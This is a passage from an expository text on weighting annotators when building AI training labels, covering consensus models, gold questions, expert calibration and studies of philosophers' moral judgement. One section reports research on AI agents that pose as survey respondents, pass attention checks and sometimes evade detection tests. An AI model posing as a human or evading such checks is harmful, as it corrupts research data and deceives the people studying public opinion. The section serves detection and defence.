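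Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, try to separate honest annotators from a colluding group by their patterns of agreement. To tell which group is honest, they have to trust one annotator or assume that most are honest, and under the second assumption they would take the crowdworkers to be the honest group. Their method also assumes that honest annotators err independently, and it needs at least five of them for a yes-or-no question. Once they have found the colluders, they merge the colluders' labels into a single vote. That would keep the crowdworkers' shared answer from being counted six times, but the two ethicists also always agree, and if the developer merged both blocs, the result would be a tie.

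The reversal depends on the crowdworkers being careful. If each of them also slips at random on 10% of the outputs, their reading still fits better, with about 317 nats lost against 385 for the ethicists' reading. If they slip on 30%, the ethicists' reading fits better, with 408 nats lost against 489, because the crowdworkers no longer agree with one another much more than with the ethicists. The method therefore works better with a careless crowd than with a careful one that shares a false belief.

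### When errors are independent

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated the conditions the method was designed for. The task was not an ethical one; annotators confirmed or rejected a category for each retail product. Each run had 1,500 items and twelve annotators who erred independently: five experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five mediocre annotators between 0.58 and 0.72, and two "adversarial" ones between 0.35 and 0.50. Three, five or seven of them voted on each item.

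Beskorovainyi compared majority vote and the Dawid-Skene method with a simpler rule used in a working price-classification system. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1. After each item, an annotator's weight rises by 0.1 if they agreed with the weighted consensus and falls by 0.1 if they disagreed, within limits of 0 and 2. The table gives the share of correct labels, averaged over 60 runs.

| Votes per item | Majority vote | Agreement rule | Dawid-Skene |
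|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

The agreement rule gained little because the weights reached their maximum of 2. An annotator who agrees with the consensus 65% of the time gains 0.03 per vote on average and reaches the maximum after about 33 votes, while one who agrees 90% of the time reaches it after about 13. With three votes per item, each annotator casts about 375 votes, so both have weights near 2 for most of the run. The median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre annotators, however many people voted on each item. Even the adversarial annotators ended at 1.9 with three votes per item, probably because each of them supplied a third of the consensus they were scored against. Their weight fell to 0.4 only with seven votes per item, the setting in which the rule outperformed majority vote.

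The Dawid-Skene method also learns from agreement, but it estimates how often each annotator errs. If it estimates two annotators' accuracies at 0.91 and 0.65, their log-odds weights are 2.31 and 0.62, so the expert counts almost four times as much. Running the agreement rule over the data up to twenty times barely changed its accuracy, so the Dawid-Skene method's advantage did not come from seeing all the items at once. The advantage did not depend on the adversarial annotators either. When Beskorovainyi replaced them with mediocre ones, the Dawid-Skene method still led by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points, and the agreement rule did no better than majority vote. When annotators missed valid items more often than they wrongly accepted invalid ones, the lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. *STABLEVAL* (2026) describes another simulation with adversarial annotators, in which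 majority vote deteriorated sharply and the Dawid-Skene method had the lowest error.

These large gains are a good reason to prefer the method when annotators differ mainly in care and skill. But the gains depend on independence, which the simulations assume. In the example of the crowdworkers and ethicists, both rules return the majority's labels. Under the agreement rule, the ethicists would get the maximum weight because they agree with the consensus 70% of the time, but they would still lose every dispute by 12 to 4.

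### One correct answer for each group

A developer who suspects that two groups see a question differently could estimate a separate answer for each. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this by extending MACE, the model in which annotators either give the true label or pick one without regard to the item. In NUTMEG, each item has one true label per group. An annotator who is trying gives their own group's label, and their competence is the probability that they are trying.

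For their main simulation, Ivey and colleagues created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. The groups held opposite true answers on a share of items that ranged from none to all. Annotators also gave random answers at average rates from 0 to 25%. Each item received five labels, or about 17 per annotator. The researchers compared NUTMEG with majority vote, the Dawid-Skene method, MACE and two other statistical models, Learning from Crowds and Bayesian Classifier Combination.

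All five comparison methods recovered the majority's answers well, but their accuracy on the minority's answers fell as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Part of this result follows from the design, because a method that gives one label per item can't match both groups when they disagree. If the groups differ on 40% of items, a method that always matches the majority matches the minority on only 60%.

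The estimates of competence are more informative. Averaged over all runs, NUTMEG's estimates correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE counted some principled disagreement as carelessness, so a developer who relied on it might have dismissed good annotators. But "true competence" in this simulation means how reliably annotators give their own group's answer, so a careful annotator from a group with a terrible moral outlook would score as highly as a careful annotator from a wise group.

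Estimating a small group's answers takes many labels per item. With five labels per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items receive no label from the minority. In a second simulation, Ivey and colleagues fixed random answering at 10% and disagreement between the groups at 20%. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to estimate its answers with 92% accuracy. With a 10% minority, even fifteen labels per item were too few to reach that accuracy. A developer with few ethicists would therefore do better to assign them deliberately to the items that matter than to buy more labels from the whole pool. NUTMEG also tended to overestimate low rates of disagreement between groups and underestimate high ones.

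The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators whose gender, age, race and education they knew. They trained classifiers on labels pooled in different ways, then tested how closely each one predicted the spread of labels from new annotators in each group. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on labels from majority vote or MACE, or on the unpooled labels. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups did not differ systematically over offensiveness, and that people within each group disagreed about things like vulgar encouragement or sarcastic unkindness.

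That explanation points to a limitation of the model, which allows only one correct answer per group and requires the developer to name the groups in advance. It would treat principled disagreement between two ethicists as carelessness. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, avoid naming groups by clustering annotators according to how often they agree. But they evaluated their results against majority-voted labels, so their test could not show whether a minority cluster was right where the majority was wrong.

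If the developer identified the crowdworkers and the ethicists as separate groups, NUTMEG could rate all eight as competent and report two answers for each of the 30 disputed outputs. This would raise the ethicists' estimated reliability, but the developer would still have to decide which group's answers to use.

### Competence as knowledge of a shared culture

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture, because they don't know the right answers or who knows them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a solution now called cultural consensus theory. It defines competence as knowledge of what a culture's members share, so it measures agreement with the group by design.

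Their model gives each informant a competence D, the probability of knowing the culture's answer. Those who don't know it guess among the L possible answers. Two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ should therefore give the same answer to a share of the questions equal to

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

For true-false questions, D equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The calculation that recovered the accuracies of Ana, Ben and Chloe then also recovers the competences from the matches, and the answers get the usual log-odds weights.

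Like the basic Dawid-Skene method, the model assumes one set of correct answers, independent errors and equally hard questions. Romney and colleagues tested it on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the real answers. The model also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. The exception was a false statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. Most of the students believed it, and the researchers wrote that they could "never guard against such errors completely."

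An answer can be correct in this theory and still be factually false. In one example, 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. Their estimated competence averaged 0.82, and the model classified every disease with a confidence above 0.9999. But 17 of the 24 said that polio, which spreads from person to person, was not contagious. That answer is useful to an anthropologist recording local beliefs, but a developer who used it to train a chatbot to give medical advice would be copying a mistake.

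*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the theory to language models and scores competence by agreement with a group's consensus. This score suits questions about a community's own views, but it is not evidence of good judgement by an outside standard, such as a professional duty.

### What the eigenvalue check can detect

Cultural consensus theory includes a check on whether a single set of answers exists. The researcher builds a table of how often each pair of people agree, corrected for guessing, and calculates its eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement the strongest underlying pattern explains, and the second measures how much the next strongest explains. By convention, the data pass if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and everyone's answers are positively related to the first pattern.

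In Guatemala, the check gave clearly different results for two sets of beliefs about disease. For contagion, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and eleven informants were negatively related to the first pattern. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no common set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had assumed they did.

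The check is much less sensitive to a small group of dissenters. The table below shows its results for eight annotators in two blocs, like the crowdworkers and ethicists, counting each person's agreement with themselves as 1.

| Blocs | Outputs in dispute | First eigenvalue ÷ second | All positively related? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 30 of 100 | 4.1 | Yes | Pass |
| 5 and 3 | 30 of 100 | 2.7 | Yes | Fail |
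| 4 and 4 | 30 of 100 | 2.3 | Yes | Fail |
| 6 and 2 | 60 of 100 | 3.2 | No | Fail |
| 8 and 0 | None | No second pattern | Yes | Pass |

The original example passes the check, so the developer would get no warning that the two ethicists disagree with everyone else on 30 outputs. The check can detect blocs of similar size, or a small bloc that usually opposes the large one, but it gives a perfect result when everyone makes the same mistake.

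Moral questions show the same pattern. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had language models play four people from each of 20 countries and answer 310 moral dilemmas per country. Every panel passed the check, with median ratios of 22 and 23 for the two models tested, although the four personas in one panel disagreed on almost a third of the dilemmas. Failing the check is not conclusive either. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios from 2.62 to 10.26 for sets of questions with known answers, and a consensus model performed well even on sets with ratios below 3.

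Researchers can check whether some annotators agree more than a single shared pattern would explain. Two annotators who each err independently on 30% of outputs should agree on 58 out of 100, but the two ethicists agree on all 100. *What makes partnerships work*, a study of beliefs about why partnerships succeed, ran tests of this kind and found signs of subgroups beneath an overall consensus. In the developer's case, such a test would show that the ethicists form a bloc, but not which bloc is right. The developer could then ask the ethicists for their reasons.

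The answer also depends on whom the researcher includes. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* reports a model fitted to 135 traditional birth attendants and lay women. The researchers left out skilled birth attendants because they wanted a community-wide view. That choice suits a study of what the community believes, but a developer who wants to know how to treat bleeding would start with the skilled attendants.

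### Why agreement is still evidence

Agreement still has value. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) points out that courts rely on it when they use juries, as do scientists when they average repeated measurements. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically and in simulations that people whose decisions resemble other people's tend to be more accurate. They confirmed this with data on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge, so the finding applies to skilled professional work as well as trivia.

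Even a very competent lone dissenter is therefore often wrong. Suppose nine annotators with a competence of 0.8 call an output acceptable, and an ethicist with a competence of 0.99 calls it harmful. If all ten err independently and the two labels are equally common, the odds that the nine are right are 4⁹ ÷ 99, or about 2,600 to 1. Justifying the ethicist's label over theirs requires explaining why nine people made the same mistake.

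A shared error would be such an explanation. If the nine all took their view from one article, and the article had an 80% chance of being right, their labels together would carry no more weight than a single label. The odds would then be 99 to 4 in favour of the ethicist, who would be right with probability 0.96. The ten labels on this output are the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish the cases, such as the annotators' answers to gold questions, whose correct answers the developer has fixed in advance.

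## Tests with known answers: gold questions and expert calibration

Gold questions let a developer test an annotator without relying on what the other annotators think. The developer mixes them in with ordinary items so that annotators cannot recognise them, then compares each annotator's answers with the answer key. The developer can then exclude annotators who score below a pass mark and count the rest equally, or treat each score as an estimate of competence and convert it into a log-odds weight. An annotator who disagrees with all the others can still score well, but only if the answer key is right.

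### What a pass shows

Different gold questions test different things. The examples below use the case of the doctor whose lucid patient has refused to let his daughter know his diagnosis.

| Kind of question | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check | "Choose 'harmful' for this item, whatever you think of it." | The annotator read the instruction |
| Factual question | "Does every patient with dementia lack the capacity to make decisions?" | The annotator knows a fact that bears on such cases |
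| Policy question | "Does the GMC's guidance allow the doctor to tell the daughter?" | The annotator can apply a written rule |
| Ethical question | "Would it be wrong to tell the daughter?" | The annotator agrees with whoever wrote the key |

Attention checks detect carelessness, so a careful annotator with a mistaken view of families will pass them all. Someone who finds the GMC's rule cruel can still answer the policy question correctly, because it only tests whether they know the rule. Only the ethical question tests moral judgement directly, and its answer key is also a moral judgement.

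### How much a short test can reveal

Suppose a developer asks ten gold questions and requires eight correct answers. The table shows how likely annotators are to pass with one attempt and with up to three attempts, each on new questions.

| Competence | Passes on one attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The test is good at removing people who guess. If 100 annotators at each competence level (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) take it once, about 5, 38 and 93 of them pass, and average competence rises from 0.70 in the full group to 0.83 among those who pass. The test is much worse at separating annotators at 0.7 from those at 0.9, especially if people can retake it.

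Calculating weights requires more precise scores than applying a pass mark. If an annotator with a competence of 0.8 answers 20 gold questions, the score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 0.09. The annotator has a 20% chance of getting 14 or fewer right, which gives a weight of 0.85 or less, and a 21% chance of getting 18 or more right, which gives a weight of at least 2.20. Two equally competent annotators could therefore get very different weights by chance. To distinguish a competence of 0.80 from one of 0.85, the developer would need to ask each annotator about 460 questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error. With 20 questions, it makes more sense to sort annotators into two or three broad groups, or to pull every score towards the average.

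### AI agents that pass the tests

These calculations assume that a person is answering. Attention checks "were effective when the primary concern was human error", according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, but language models can follow instructions too. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person. The agent ran mainly on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

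To find out how common such agents are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave twelve detection tests to 211 people in person, several AI agents, and respondents on seven online platforms (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*). Five tests separated the people from the agents, but the attention check did not. Those five detected signs such as unnaturally even typing, or obedience to instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and 41% of those recruited from Mechanical Turk through the firm CloudResearch.

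Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. The low figure for Prolific is consistent with a study by the company's own staff. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who consult a chatbot and then answer for themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question.

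Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers removed the suspected AI responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. People who let AI take their surveys may simply approve of doing so. Either way, a developer who pooled all the ratings would have misjudged what the public thinks.

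Gold questions can increase the share of labels that come from a language model instead of people. Suppose 100 people apply to be annotators and 40 of them use the same language model to do the work. If the model always passes the test and half of the other 60 applicants fail, the share of annotators using the model rises from 40% to 57%. With five labels per item, the model then supplies most of the labels on 63% of items, up from 32%. The annotators using it would also tend to make the same mistakes, and the Dawid-Skene method would treat their agreement as evidence of competence.

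Even if the model's answers were sensible, the developer would lose the firsthand experience that crowdworkers were meant to contribute. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI agent can answer fluently about a shampoo it has never used. It can likewise answer questions about nursing a dying parent without ever having done so.

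Developers therefore need to check who is answering separately from how well they answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the detection tests, because knowing them in advance helps people evade them. The tests never caught one agent whose designer fully knew them, although it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

### Crowdworkers and known answers

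The classic evidence on gold-based weights dates from when developers could assume that crowdworkers were human. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers for five language tasks that experts had already done. In one, the workers rated 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The researchers averaged the ratings of several workers and measured how closely the result followed the experts' ratings. On average, four workers were needed to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear.

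The standard in this task was agreement with other experts, so the figure of four is the number of crowdworkers needed to reproduce the experts' view of a headline. It is often taken as the number of crowdworkers worth one expert, but if the experts had shared a mistake, workers who avoided it would have scored worse.

Snow and colleagues tested weights on two tasks, each with two possible answers: whether one sentence follows from another, and which of two events came first. They estimated each worker's confusion matrix from gold examples, adding an imaginary answer to avoid extreme values, then applied the resulting weights to held-out examples. Weighted voting was more accurate than majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the first task and 3.4 on the second. In the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, the Dawid-Skene method beat majority vote by 3.0 points on the same sentence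 pairs without using gold questions. The comparison is rough because Snow and colleagues averaged over pools of two to ten workers, but it suggests that gold questions add little when the crowd is usually right.

In another task, workers had to decide what "president" meant in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the experts' answer only once, by nine votes to one, and in that case the experts had mistakenly classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company. If this passage had been a gold question, the nine workers who answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

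Weights are most useful if some annotators are much better than the rest. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, looked for such annotators in seven crowdsourced datasets with known answers, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets and recognising birds. In most datasets, the best workers were only slightly more accurate than a typical one. Some workers had perfect records, but simulated workers of ordinary ability often got just as many perfect records by luck. The clearest exception was the bird dataset, in which a distinct group of workers did much better than the others. Questions about medical confidentiality may be more like recognising birds than judging tweets, since they depend on knowledge most people lack. But Burrell and Schoenebeck looked for experts within a crowd, so their results don't show how much better a trained doctor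 or ethicist would do.

Burrell and Schoenebeck also found that accuracy depended on which answer was correct. The typical worker's accuracy differed by 38 percentage points between positive and negative tweets. A gold test therefore needs a sensible mix of correct answers. The cautious annotator described earlier, who labels 95% of harmful outputs and 60% of acceptable ones correctly, would score 8.8 out of 10 on average if eight of the ten gold items were harmful, but only 6.7 if two were. With a pass mark of eight, the mix could determine whether this annotator is hired.

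### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis in the 1980s, is the most thoroughly tested system of performance weights. It combines experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, and analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning. It relies on seed questions, which differ from ordinary gold questions because the experts aren't expected to know the answers. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the model, experts should instead be able to give ranges that reliably contain most of the true values.

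For one seed question, experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. The analyst then calculates two scores.

- Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall where the expert's probabilities imply. It is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least as badly by chance. If the ranges of such an expert really had a 90% chance of containing each true value, at least two out of ten would miss 26% of the time, but at least seven would miss only about once in 110,000 times.
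- Information measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are. It penalises experts who protect themselves with very wide ranges.

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well therefore get more weight, and ordinary gold questions do not measure this ability.

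Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, performance weights did better in 32 studies. Because that comparison favours performance weights, they also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

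The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, they had lower average statistical accuracy than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54), but Colson and Cooke found that they were about twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's single best estimate was from the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. The errors with equal weights were therefore only about 13% larger than those with performance weights, so by this measure, asking experts how uncertain they were brought a bigger improvement than weighting them unequally.

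Earlier tests were less favourable. In the first, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies by other researchers found no significant difference. Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and it lands heads five times in ten. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives each side a 50% chance. With one of the tails removed, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift against the removed result.

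That reply answers the statistical objection, but small sets of seed questions remain a problem. Colson and Cooke report that removing a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. In one of their studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many seed questions the researchers used to set the performance weights.

A deeper objection is that success on seed questions may not measure expertise in the question that matters. When Bolger and Rowe criticised the model, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply in *Risk Analysis*, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle the matter. Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether differences between experts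 are just luck by randomly reassigning answers among the members of each panel. Performance almost never varied as much within the reshuffled panels as within the real ones. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at seed questions, but weaker evidence that they are better at the questions the client cares about, whose answers usually remain unknown.

These data also allow a rare comparison of agreement with truth. Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) examined 40 panels with at least ten experts each. Two experts counted as agreeing on a question if both their ranges contained the true value or both missed it. In panels that were accurate overall, the experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the most accurate, while in inaccurate panels they tended to be the least accurate. Averaged over all the panels, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy.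 Cooke calls the pattern "hardly surprising", and it follows partly from how he defined agreement. Still, it shows that real expert panels can be wrong together often enough for agreement to mislead.

### Writing a key for ethical questions

A laboratory can establish how many beef samples are contaminated, but somebody has to choose the answer to an ethical question, and the choice of cases affects what the test can measure.

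A cautious developer might use only cases on which everyone agrees, such as whether a nurse may steal from a patient. These cases can expose careless or malicious annotators, but they cannot reveal a shared error, because no one in the pool disagrees with the answer key. The six crowdworkers and two ethicists in the earlier example would all get full marks on the outputs they agreed about. Burrell and Schoenebeck left a real dataset out of their analysis because it gave correct answers only for items on which the workers had been unanimous.

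Contested cases do separate annotators, but by whether they agree with the person who wrote the answer key. If that person is an ethicist who puts outcomes first, an equally careful ethicist who puts duties first will lose marks. Weighting annotators by these scores removes the dependence on the majority but may make the weights depend on one person.

One remedy is to publish a reason with each answer. For the doctor's case, the key could state that disclosure is wrong because the patient is lucid and has refused, and nobody else is in danger. Reviewers can then check whether those facts are true and support the answer, and annotators who disagree can challenge a specific point. A written reason might have exposed the mistake about the Egyptian president. The developer could also ask annotators for their reasons and score those. The *MoReBench* criteria gave similar scores to good arguments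 for opposite conclusions, which suggests that reasons can be scored without deciding in advance which verdict is correct. Scoring reasons takes much longer than checking labels, though, and markers can still favour familiar arguments.

Another remedy is to write several answer keys, each from a different moral tradition. Suppose duties come first in one key and outcomes come first in another, and the two keys differ on 6 of 20 questions. The table shows the average scores of a careful annotator who always follows the duty key and a careless one who follows the outcome key but makes random mistakes on 30% of the questions.

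| Annotator | Score on the duty key | Score on the outcome key |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, puts duties first | 20 | 14 |
| Careless, puts outcomes first | 11.6 | 14 |

The two annotators would look equally competent if the developer used only the outcome key, but with both keys the developer can see that the careful one has a consistent view. The developer still can't tell from the keys which tradition is right, because they measure only how faithfully people follow one. Someone with a sensible position that fits neither key would also look careless.

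The most defensible option is to test annotators only on the parts of a question that have checkable answers. This fits Coyne's advice to split a broad question into parts. Scores on the GMC's guidance would then affect only the labels about professional duties. A developer who also used them to weight judgements of callousness would be assuming that people who know the rules are better judges of callousness. A hospital lawyer might answer every question about the guidance correctly and have no better idea than a crowdworker of how the father would feel if he learned about the call.

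## Studies of the annotators: what ethicists, specialists, engineers and crowdworkers are reliable at

A developer who cannot write a satisfactory answer key might instead give more weight to annotators with credentials, such as a doctorate in ethics or a medical licence. This makes sense only if people with the credential answer the question at hand better than people without it. Researchers have studied ethicists, specialists, engineers and crowdworkers, but because correctness is hard to measure, they have mostly looked at how stable people's judgements are or how closely they match other people's.

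### The dispute over moral expertise

In *Introduction*, a chapter on the problem of moral expertise, Watson and Guidry-Grimes note that many people find it scandalous for a doctor to ask a moral expert about the ethics of a treatment plan, though asking a kidney specialist about a patient with renal disease seems prudent. Some sceptics object because they think there is nothing to know about morality, and others because they think everyone is equally well placed to know it. Still others accept that moral experts exist but doubt that anyone else can recognise them. If they are right, a developer would not know whose labels to favour.

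*Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that, other things being equal, people who understand a moral problem better should also judge it better. It therefore finds inconsistent what it describes as the dominant view, that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging what is right. In the confidentiality case, for example, an ethicist who sees why it matters that the father is lucid is less likely to confuse his case with that of a patient who can no longer decide. But understanding the arguments may still leave a question open, as it did when the *MoReBench* experts argued well for opposite conclusions.

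Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, set two conditions for calling philosophers experts. Their intuitions must differ from those of ordinary people, and irrelevant factors must be less likely to influence them. Giving ethicists' labels extra weight would change nothing if they gave the same labels as everyone else, and it would be harder to justify if irrelevant factors swayed them just as much.

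### How order and wording affect philosophers

The order in which people read two cases should not affect whether they think the cases differ morally. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether it does for philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. One pair of cases came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, a bystander diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the "push" case, the bystander stops it by pushing a heavy person into its path. The table shows how many respondents rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

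| Group | "Switch" first | "Push" first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People's opinion of pushing was fairly stable, but those who read about pushing first tended to lower their opinion of the switch to match. The gap between the columns is the minimum share of people whose answer depended on the order, so at least 19% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the cases in the opposite order. The study found effects of similar size in all groups for two other kinds of case, one comparing drunk drivers who behaved identically but caused different harm, and the other comparing harming someone with failing to help.

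In a second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to respond, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller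 among the other philosophers, at 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be chance.

The same study tested the effect of wording. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the outcomes were identical. In the first such scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

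Averaged over the two wordings, philosophers chose the gamble 55.5% of the time. This would give them a log-odds weight of only 0.22 on this question if the gamble was right, and a negative weight if the certain option was right. Perhaps neither choice was right, since both programmes save 200 people on average. If so, the only clear mistake was to let the wording decide. Some psychologists argue that even this is not a mistake, because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario, but answers to it shifted towards those given under the opposite wording.

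Disagreement within a group also limits how reliable the group can be. When a question has one right answer, the share of a group that gets it right cannot exceed the share that chose the most popular answer. About 60% of the philosophers said that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect, so at most about 60% of them were right, compared with at most about 55% of the other academics. On this question, a philosophy degree could justify at most a slightly larger weight, and only if the majority of philosophers are right.

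Rini (2015) objected that philosophers in the early experiments already knew the cases and other participants did not, so the groups were performing different tasks. *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* replies that this objection depends on empirical premises for which Rini gives no evidence. A better response is to test more effects on more cases, as Horvath and Wiegmann did in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They preregistered their experiment (published the plan before collecting the data) and gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each designed to produce a different framing effect. In one, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but this will divert the shark towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether the man should make the noise, with the result described as either the five being saved or the fisherman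 being killed.

Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups, and the effect was slightly but not significantly larger in laypeople. Philosophers did better on two scenarios, the one with the shark and one modelled on the disease problem, although the wording of the latter still affected them significantly. Horvath and Wiegmann accept that the advantage on the shark scenario would not be statistically significant after correcting for five tests. The advantage on the disease problem would remain significant, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no such advantage. This may be because Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople, so the benefit may come from higher education in general.

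These experiments give little reason to weight ethicists more heavily for quick verdicts on short cases. But they measured stability, and a stable judgement can be wrong. They also did not test how well philosophers argue. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. A developer might therefore get more from ethicists by asking them to write or check reasons than by giving their votes extra weight.

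The experiments also show that when every annotator sees the same wording, it can push ethicists and crowdworkers toward the same error. In the disease problem, a large pool from either group would choose the gamble under one wording and the certain option under the other. Changing the weights cannot correct this error, but varying the wording and order between annotators can reveal it, because the pool will then split.

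### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

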